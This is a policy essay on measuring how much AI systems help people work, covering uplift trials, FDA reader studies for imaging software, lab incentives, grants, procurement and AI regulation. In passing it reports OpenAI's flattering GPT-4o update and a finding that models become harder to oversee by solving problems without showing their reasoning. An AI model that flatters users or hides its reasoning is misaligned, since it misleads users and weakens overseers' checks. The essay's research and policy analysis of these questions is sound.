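Safety is another reason to measure unaided work. OpenAI wants all labs to be required to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the September report came out, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Kinniment and colleagues at METR likewise chose their November tests for their relevance to speeding up AI research. Adding measures of assistance is therefore more realistic than replacing measures of autonomy with them.

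Anthropic's Economic Index already reports the longest tasks that succeed in real sessions with users, as Kulveit and colleagues note. Users pick tasks that suit Claude, correct its output and do some of the work themselves, so the result reflects what people and the model achieve together. Because Anthropic can calculate it from existing logs, it costs about as little as an automated benchmark.

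### Why labs pay for trials of biological misuse

Labs do pay for trials with people when they fear that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. They report these trials in system cards, the documents released with a model that describe its tests and risks.

For Claude Opus 4's May 2025 system card, Anthropic gave relatively unskilled participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use only the internet. Others could also use Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, without the usual safeguards. The control group's plans scored 25% on average, those written with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those written with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the control group's average. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them as a precaution.

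Someone who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with language models or with the internet alone. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models may still have helped with individual steps, but the trial was too small to be sure. A written test of either the models or the participants would not have shown how hard the practical work was.

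Labs have run such trials for dangerous uses partly because the results affect a decision. Anthropic's safety policy ties stricter safeguards to what a model could help people do, whereas no lab is known to delay a model because it helps ordinary users too little. Labs can also judge usefulness from sales, though imperfectly, but they cannot wait for similar feedback about weapons.

A misuse trial that finds no uplift gives the lab evidence that its model is safe to release, while the same result for a coding assistant is embarrassing and competitors can quote it. Labs therefore have a reason to design weak misuse trials, for example by giving participants too little time to learn to use the model well. Outsiders need to check the design.

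A lab could copy the useful part of this precedent by tying a decision to a measure of assistance. For example, it might promise to require approval for an agent's actions by default until users in a trial catch a set share of its serious errors. A poor result would then keep the approval requirement in place, which would give the trial a purpose beyond marketing.

### Saving human trials for models close to release

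Kulveit and colleagues would control costs by using people only in the last of three tiers. A lab with 40 versions of a model could run standalone benchmarks on all of them, test the best five with simulated users, and then test only the final candidate and the model it replaces with real participants. At the $67,000 per model estimated above, testing those two with people would cost $134,000, compared with about $2.7 million for all 40 versions.

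They also sketch a first trial using real problems from open-source software projects. It would compare people working alone, people working with an AI system in real time, people working with an AI that works separately and returns its results later, and the AI working alone. The evaluator would record the number of problems solved under each arrangement, the quality of the code, the time taken, and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI. Participants would also do tasks without AI before and after the session to show whether they had learned anything. Software suits such a trial because the results are fairly objective and there are many possible participants, though METR's experience suggests that few programmers would now volunteer to work without AI.

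Kulveit and colleagues expect shared platforms to make studies with human participants cheaper, and note that drug companies can already hire specialist firms to recruit patients for clinical trials. But a lab that built such a platform would also help its competitors, so each lab has a reason to wait for another to pay for one.

The scheme's main weakness is that people test a model only after its developer has made most of the important choices using simulated users, which often behave differently from real ones. A small human study of two early versions would show whether people and simulated users prefer the same one, while the developer could still change those choices.

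The lab would pay for all three tiers, and its users would gain the most. The parts already exist. CollabLLM trained a model with simulated users before testing it on 201 people. No leading lab appears to have published results from all three tiers for a major model.

### Scores from independent evaluators

An independent evaluator can test most models without the lab's help by buying access to them like any other customer. METR explains how to measure the value of an agent with two curves, and suggests that evaluators can use the same measures for a person and an agent working together. One curve, s_H(x), is the quality of the work a person produces with a budget of x dollars. The other, which can be written s_T(x), is the quality that the team produces with the same budget, including both the person's time and the agent's computing. The saving is

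saving = max over x of [s_H⁻¹(s_T(x)) − x]

where s_H⁻¹ gives the amount a person alone would have to spend to reach that quality. If a programmer and an agent produce something for $200 that the programmer alone would need $500 to match, they save $300 at that budget. The evaluator repeats this for other budgets and reports the largest saving.

The calculation includes the cost of human time, which a comparison of team scores leaves out. However, an autonomous system can still score higher than a team, since an agent that did the same work alone for $50 would save $450. Also, no one can calculate the saving when the team's work is better than a person could produce at any price. METR warns that many measures based on human performance will fail in this way for strong teams.

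Independent evaluators have tested uplift, but they do not routinely score each new model on it. METR, which accepts donations, ran its trials with programmers partly because it considers their productivity an important factor in accelerating AI research. It studies autonomous agents for much the same reason. A commercial evaluator might want to serve buyers instead, but if it sells services to labs, it could hesitate to publish evidence that people do worse with a client's model.

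If an evaluator established such a score, some labs would probably report it. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Fable 5.2 with its result on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that another company had built. Labs prefer to quote tests they do well on, so the evaluator would have to publish every model's result, including those the labs leave out.

### Requests from customers

A large employer could ask for evidence before buying. For example, a company that wants an assistant for 5,000 accountants could ask each seller for the unaided, solo and team scores on a set of accounting tasks. The seller would pay for the trial and recover the cost through its price, and the buyer would be less likely to buy a tool that did not help.

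There is little public sign that customers are demanding such figures. Each buyer wants results for its own kind of work, so a lab could face hundreds of different requests. Buyers in one industry could agree on a common set of tasks, but a company that has paid for its own trial gains little by sharing the results with competitors.

Customers may not want to reward assistance. If the AI alone scores as well as the accountants who use it, some employers will see that as a reason to employ fewer accountants. Pressure from customers would make labs report human trials more often, but not necessarily build more assistive systems. Labs are more likely to build them where the customer needs a person to take responsibility for the result, or where the user is paying to learn.

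### Randomised tests inside products

Labs can also compare models through A/B tests, which randomly assign existing users of their products to different models. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists these tests as one way to run centaur evaluations, along with crowd work and public competitions between human-AI teams. Recruitment costs almost nothing, and nobody has to work without AI.

Such tests can detect very small effects. By the formula used earlier for uplift trials, a comparison with 100,000 users per model has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.0125 standard deviations (2.8 × √(4/200,000)). In a trial with 110 people, the difference would have to be 0.53 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

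Labs routinely test their products, but they often measure the wrong thing. OpenAI tried the flattering GPT-4o update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. To measure assistance, a lab would need to track what happened to the work afterward. For a coding tool, it could record whether a change was still in the project a month later and how much human editing it had needed. These are only indirect signs of benefit, since people may leave bad code in place because they haven't noticed the fault.

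Kulveit and colleagues argue that developers must check what such a signal measures before they train models to improve it. As with votes, a lab could give set tasks to some users from each group, grade the results, and see whether the model that does best on the tasks also does best in the product data. It could then repeat the check after training.

The lab pays for these tests and gains most from them, so they are probably the easiest way to improve measurement inside a company. They are less certain to lead to public reporting. In 2014 Facebook's researchers published an experiment in which the company had altered the news feeds of about 689,000 people to see how this affected their emotions. Critics objected that these users had not given informed consent. A lab that keeps its tests private avoids such criticism and the embarrassment of a poor result. Outsiders would gain only if labs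 asked users to opt in and committed in advance to publishing the results.

### Pressure from mathematicians and other professions

The people whose work labs use as a benchmark can object to what the labs count as success. On September 11, 2026, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that labs harm mathematics by treating those problems as a benchmark.

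The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and they describe a case of Goodhart's law in detail. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it almost always required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. Labs can now produce a solution without this process, and often announce it before anyone has written it up properly or credited earlier work.

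Within a week the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the declaration. He accepts that understanding is what matters but argues that its meaning changes. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and Nguyen thinks that a community of mathematicians can also learn to interpret what AI produces. That may be true, but interpreting it takes years of work, and if a benchmark only counts solved problems, a lab gets no credit for funding that work.

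The International Mathematical Union supports an earlier appeal, the Leiden Declaration. According to the University of Edinburgh, it calls for companies to meet the standards expected of academic research when they use AI commercially. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, praises AI's possibilities as an honestly used "research assistant" but says that this is only a small part of what is happening.

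Mathematicians have some influence because labs value their approval. In June, Michael Harris of Columbia University said the labs were using mathematics to attract investment, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Shortly before, OpenAI had released a video in which Terence Tao praised its products' potential to support research. Tao signed the medallists' declaration in September.

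After the declaration, labs still used open problems to show what their models can do. OpenAI posted its 722 mathematical manuscripts less than four weeks later. The medallists had not proposed another measure, so a lab that agreed with them would not have known what to report instead. The medallists could ask labs to publish how long specialists need to read a proof before they can answer questions about it, the measure of understanding suggested earlier. Labs could pay the specialists, and an independent mathematical society could choose them and set the questions.

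No profession appears to have persuaded labs to report a score of this kind. Journals and conferences can influence labs more directly than a petition can, because they set the conditions for accepting work. STOC, the computer science conference, has already required authors to explain their papers on video. A mathematics journal could similarly require anyone submitting an AI-written proof, including a lab, to provide evidence that specialists had understood it.

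## What funders and governments could do to put such metrics to use

A government can require evidence of uplift before a company sells a product. The strongest precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already does this in effect for some of the software that helps doctors read medical images. The maker has to show that doctors do better with the software than without it.

### How a reader study works

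Detection software marks places on an X-ray or scan that may be abnormal. For several common kinds, such as programs that look for breast cancer on mammograms, federal regulations require test results showing that the software improves the performance of the people who read the images. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives companies nonbinding advice on how to produce those results.

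In the usual test, a group of clinicians, called readers, judges the same images with and without the software. The company collects images from real patients, establishes which show disease, and decides in advance how to analyze the results and what will count as success. Ideally every reader judges every image both ways, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of images.

The procedure depends on how doctors will use the product. If it is a second check, readers judge each image without the software and then again as soon as its marks appear. If the marks are available throughout, readers judge the images once with the marks and once without them, in sessions at least four weeks apart so that they forget what they saw.

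Readers rate how suspicious each image looks, for example from 1 to 100. A common summary of these ratings is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a random image with disease above a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. AUC works like Rabanser and colleagues' discrimination measure. The FDA also recommends reporting the share of diseased cases that readers catch and the share of healthy cases they clear.

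Yuba and Iwasaki (2022), in *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices*, collected the results for products that the FDA had cleared. These are five of them:

| Product | What it looks for | Readers | Cases | AUC without AI | AUC with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OsteoDetect | Wrist fractures | 24 | 200 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| FractureDetect | 12 types of fracture | 24 | 175 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
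| Transpara 1.3 | Breast cancer | 14 | 240 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ProFound AI 2.0 | Breast cancer | 24 | 260 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Genius AI Detection | Breast cancer | 17 | 390 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

With OsteoDetect, readers caught 80% of fractures instead of 74%, and cleared 91% of healthy wrists instead of 88%. The study needed 9,600 readings (24 × 200 × 2). At two minutes each, they would take 320 hours of clinicians' time, which a company can afford to pay for when it expects to sell the product for years.

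The study measures uplift but not synergy. A program that scored 0.95 alone could pass even if readers who used it scored only 0.88, as long as they scored lower without it. The choice of images can also affect the result. Companies usually include far more diseased cases than a clinic would see, because a realistic sample would have to be enormous. The FDA acknowledges that this probably changes how readers perform. People miss targets more often when they are rare, as in Wolfe's luggage experiment, and well under 1% of screening mammograms show cancer.

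The benefits of a tool in ordinary practice need a separate check. The FDA approved the first program for detecting cancer on mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later paid extra when clinics used such software. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared readings by 271 radiologists. The radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, so Medicare had been paying for a tool with no apparent benefit. Newer software has done better. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using Transpara found 29% more cancers than under the usual practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram, and they did 44% fewer readings.

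### Why most products avoided reader studies

Companies can sell triage software, which moves suspicious cases to the front of the queue, without a reader study. The main evidence is a standalone test, in which the software classifies images by itself. Of the 45 cleared products that Yuba and Iwasaki examined, 35 were cleared based on standalone tests. Of those 35, 31 were triage tools and four were updates to existing products.

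Yuba and Iwasaki classed the remaining ten as reader studies but listed no readers for two of them. Both are eye tests for diabetics, and at least one, IDx-DR, makes its diagnosis without a clinician. A test that works without a clinician doesn't need a reader study, although IDx-DR's maker did have to test it on 900 patients.

Triage tools have become the most common kind of FDA-cleared AI product for interpreting medical images. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) counted 104 such products cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Triage tools made up 59% of them and detection tools 19%. All 14 products for bleeding in the brain were triage tools.

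Some companies probably chose triage because the testing is easier. *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that guides companies through FDA review, says that triage tools can often avoid complex reader studies and are a likely first step for developers of large general-purpose models. But companies also had a good medical reason to build triage tools, because a stroke patient needs treatment within minutes. Nobody has measured how many companies would have built something else under different rules.

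The easier route also leads to less helpful products. Triage software may not mark the suspicious area, so a radiologist who is told that a scan is urgent still has to search all of it. Doctors may also rely on triage software for tasks its maker didn't test. The FDA has reminded them that triage software for blocked brain arteries cannot rule out a blockage.

Whether medical AI is tested with doctors before approval depends heavily on the regulator, as a comparison between the United States and Japan shows. The maker of GI Genius, which looks for growths in the colon, ran a randomised trial with 685 patients before the software went on sale in the United States. Doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not. Japan's regulator approved six AI products for examining the colon, including some that do much the same job, based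 only on tests of the software by itself.

Across radiology, tests with clinicians are rare. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found that only 56 of 717 products (8%) had been tested with human participants. That figure understates the rule's strength, because many of the 717 only process images and would not need a reader study. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* adds that some apparent gaps may reflect how little companies disclose. Tests of patient outcomes are even rarer. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, researchers had tested only three of the AI devices cleared by December 2025 on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

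The FDA has nevertheless defended its reviews. In October 2025 the company Harrison.ai asked it to let makers with an earlier clearance skip the review of similar products, which would have given them more freedom to choose their tests. The FDA refused in April 2026. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that over several years the FDA had put on hold every application that eventually succeeded in one product category, partly because of faults in the testing or results. Many of these applications came from companies that already had a clearance. The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would notice when software went wrong, since radiologists often need a biopsy to find out whether a suspicious mammogram shows cancer.

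### FDA's ideas for generative AI

Reader studies suit software with one narrow task but are harder to use for a chatbot that answers any medical question. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such products, which is not official guidance and changes no rules. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that a company would need more evidence if its product acts more independently or if a wrong output could do more harm.

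The company would begin with automated tests of many of the qualities that ordinary benchmarks neglect, including whether the product defers to a clinician when it should, gives consistent answers to reworded questions, avoids refusing too often, and stops for human approval before an irreversible action. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the product in a hospital without showing its output to staff, or by having clinicians judge its answers to real cases. A trial with patients would not always be necessary.

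Asking for more evidence as autonomy increases would give companies a reason to keep a clinician in charge, but also a reason to describe an autonomous product as an assistant. The FDA says it would judge a product by what it does, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower the requirements. A bigger weakness is that most of the proposed tests examine the product's output, so a company could pass them without learning whether clinicians make better decisions with the product. The FDA could close this gap by requiring a comparison of clinicians' decisions with and without the product whenever its maker claims that it helps them decide.

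### The case for government support

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to encourage AI that assists people well beyond medicine. They argue that companies invest too little in AI that makes workers' skills more valuable, for reasons that affect both buyers and makers of AI.

An employer may automate work to weaken its employees' bargaining position, even when this lowers output. Suppose a factory earns $100 for each product it makes, of which skilled workers receive $30 and shareholders $70. A machine reduces earnings per product to $95, but the workers who remain are easier to replace and receive only $15. Shareholders get $80, so they gain although the factory produces less value. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

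Developers build what these employers will buy. The largest developers already specialise in automation, and start-ups copy them in the hope of selling to them or working on their platforms. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is machines that are better than people at everything. They acknowledge that their evidence on where investment goes is anecdotal. The Brookings version of their paper says that these failures lead to underinvestment, but the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version says only that they "may" do so.

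Three of the nine proposals could support better measurement: using public spending on health and education to influence what developers build, directing research grants toward collaboration between people and AI, and holding competitions with prizes. The other six include changes to tax, competition law and professional licensing. None of the three specifies how an agency would measure whether a product helps workers, so they depend on metrics like those in the earlier sections.

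### What the critics say

The economist Joshua Gans finds the definition of "pro-worker" AI contradictory. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people a skill makes that skill less scarce. Gans points out that schools do the same. Once nearly everyone could read, literacy no longer earned a high wage, yet few people would call universal education bad for workers.

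Gans also thinks that Acemoglu and colleagues fail to connect their policies to a market failure. A pollution tax, for example, corrects a specific price, because polluters do not otherwise pay for the damage they cause. He sees no equally clear link for the nine proposals, which he calls a "laundry list" of things the three economists would like anyway.

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, builds on Gans's argument and adds that officials know too little to choose the right technologies. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service, though many people had expected the machines to eliminate tellers.

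The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* argues that officials trying to steer AI would have to predict whether a tool will help workers or replace them, how much it will raise productivity, whether the firm or its suppliers will then hire more people, and which later inventions will depend on it. The largest AI companies understand the technology better than regulators do, so they might shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. However, the group considers research grants different from steering, because officials can award them without forecasting the demand for labour.

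The objections are strong against policies that reward technology for its expected effect on jobs or wages, but much weaker against paying to measure uplift. A trial can establish how much better accountants work with a program without predicting what they will earn in ten years. Markets are also known to undersupply such information, because whoever pays for a trial shares the benefit with competitors. Governments already fund weather data and basic research for the same reason.

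This argument supports only part of what Acemoglu and colleagues want. A tool with high uplift can still lower experts' pay by letting beginners compete with them, so a funder who rewards uplift should not promise higher wages.

### Research grants

Grants are the easiest way to start, because a foundation or research agency can add a topic to an existing programme. The grants could fund a bank of tasks, a pool of participants and a new trial whenever a major model is released.

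Acemoglu and colleagues report that the US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development from 2022 to 2024, and they believe this is enough to make a difference. It is certainly enough to fund measurement. The programmers' pay in METR's first trial came to roughly $74,000, so 1% of one year's spending would cover participants' pay in about 400 trials of that size.

Federal funding is too small to compete with the labs over what they build. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than five times the annual federal figure. Companies also hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

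No funder appears to have a standing programme for centaur evaluations, which test people and AI working together. The nearest precedent is a November 2023 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. It invited studies of the real-world effects of language models, including randomised trials of how much they raise people's productivity. But the result of a single trial is soon out of date. A funder who wants to influence labs should pay for the same test for at least five years and require the evaluator to publish every model's score.

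### Prizes

Acemoglu and colleagues prefer competitions to contracts that specify a product in advance, because a competition lets several approaches fail before one succeeds. They doubt that it would be politically acceptable in the United States for so many publicly funded firms to fail. A prize avoids part of this problem by paying only the winners, and US agencies have had general authority to offer prizes since 2010.

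Their model is DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest to complete a desert course of about 140 miles. None got further than eight miles. The next year five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's won $2 million. Several of the engineers later led self-driving car projects, so a small prize helped to start an industry. But the contest rewarded autonomy, because its rules allowed nobody to help the vehicles.

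A prize for assistance would have to reward joint work. A small precedent is a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs with three computers beat teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were unusually good at using their machines, and the main risk for a funder is that developers who chose their own participants would recruit the most skilled users they could find. The organiser should assign people to systems at random and also run each system alone on the same tasks. To win, a team would have to do better than the system did alone.

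A few million dollars would attract universities and start-ups, but would mean little to a leading lab except as publicity.

### Public purchasing

Governments have far more influence as customers. Acemoglu and colleagues note that public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and that public money covers 92% of spending on schools. They suggest that agencies set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, and buy products that meet those goals. Medicare could also pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI, which would create a market for tools that extend their skills.

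The American government has changed a whole sector this way before. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to make hospitals adopt electronic health records, and the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. But the government paid for adoption and for the use of particular features, not for time saved. In 2016 Christine Sinsky and colleagues found that doctors spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. The study did not show how much of this the new systems caused, but it is a reason not to pay for AI by the number of staff who use it.

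A school district could ask for a trial before it signs a contract for an AI tool. In 2024, researchers at Stanford tested Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what human tutors might say next, with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was nine points among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The district's trial could make a similar comparison, using a test that pupils take without AI.

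In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran a separate evaluation that included watching people work, and found no robust evidence that the tool had made them more productive. Self-reports have repeatedly proved too optimistic, so contracts for such tools should depend on work that someone has graded.

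US federal rules do not require agencies to compare their staff's work with and without an AI system. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and keep appropriate human oversight. AI counts as high-impact if it is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The budget office could also require this comparison without a new law, though Acemoglu and colleagues warn that the government lacks the experts it would need to set goals and judge the results.

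Labs might agree to provide the evidence, because they value government customers for more than the money. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1. But an agency under pressure to cut staff might still choose the most autonomous product, regardless of how much it helps people do their work.

### Evaluation standards

Public evaluation bodies already test leading models, but mostly to find dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute measures what models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and has run uplift studies of harmful uses. In December 2026 it reported that models were becoming harder to oversee because they solve more problems without showing their reasoning. Useful assistance depends on people being able to supervise a model, but this finding doesn't measure how well models assist people.

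In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation likewise concentrates on capabilities and security. In 2024 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, launched a programme called ARIA that came closer to measuring assistance. ARIA tests AI applications by examining the model, trying to make it misbehave, and having ordinary people use it. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models lists human uplift studies among the methods for assessing severe risks.

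These bodies therefore know how to run the necessary trials. They could add a beneficial task to a misuse study, with the same participants and models, at a modest extra cost. Developers could still decline to take part, and an evaluator with a limited budget would reasonably prioritize studying bioweapons risk over measuring how much AI helps accountants.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

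The article does not specify how to measure whether oversight is effective. A maker could provide a clear manual and a stop button while supervisors still missed half of the system's errors. European standards bodies are writing detailed technical standards for complying with the Act, which could, for example, require typical supervisors to catch a set share of planted errors after several hours of normal work. If the standards instead describe only documents and controls, makers will provide only those. The next article, on accuracy and robustness, requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks, so it offers a clearer route for introducing reliability measures.

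Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the National Law Review reported that month. The delay gives the standards bodies time to test supervisors before they settle on a requirement. Even then, the duty will fall on makers of particular high-risk systems, and a lab that only supplies the underlying model will be affected mainly through its customers.

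### Bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
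| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties |

None of the provisions that Transformer describes would measure how well models help people. "Oversight" in these proposals mainly means the government's supervision of developers, not a user's supervision of an agent. The SAFE AI Act would affect reliability most, because a developer that had to pay for its agents' unintended actions would want fewer of them. The developer could reduce them by keeping people in charge or by making agents reliable enough to work alone.

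If one of the proposals passed, the new regulator could require labs to publish the unaided, solo and team scores for each major model. It would have to specify the tasks and participants precisely, or labs would choose definitions that suited them, as companies did with California's disengagement reports. Congress would also have to agree that a safety regulator should deal with usefulness, which seems unlikely while its members worry mainly about disasters.

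### Which levers to use first

The levers that are easiest to use would have the least direct effect on the leading labs. This ranking is a judgment, with 1 as the most feasible or the most influential:

| Lever | Feasibility | Likely effect on leading labs |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 1 | 5 |
| Prizes | 2 | 6 |
| Evaluation standards | 3 | 3 |
| Public purchasing | 4 | 2 |
| Device approval | 5 | 4 |
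| Law | 6 | 1 |

A legal duty would have the greatest effect because no lab could ignore it, but it needs a majority in Congress and a metric that can survive a legal challenge. Purchasing would have the second-greatest effect because it offers labs revenue, and health and education are large enough markets to matter even to companies of Anthropic's size. But it ranks fourth for feasibility because thousands of hospitals and school districts make their own buying decisions. Device approval already works for detection software, but it covers only products with a medical purpose, and makers of triage tools would strongly oppose extending reader studies to their products.

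Grants have less direct effect on AI labs than most other options because the labs do not need the money. They should still come first, since every other option depends on a test of how well AI assists people, and no such test yet exists in a form that officials could adopt. A funder could spend a few million dollars on a test for one kind of work, such as tutoring, and repeat it with each new generation of models. A large school system could then make a good result a condition of its next contract.
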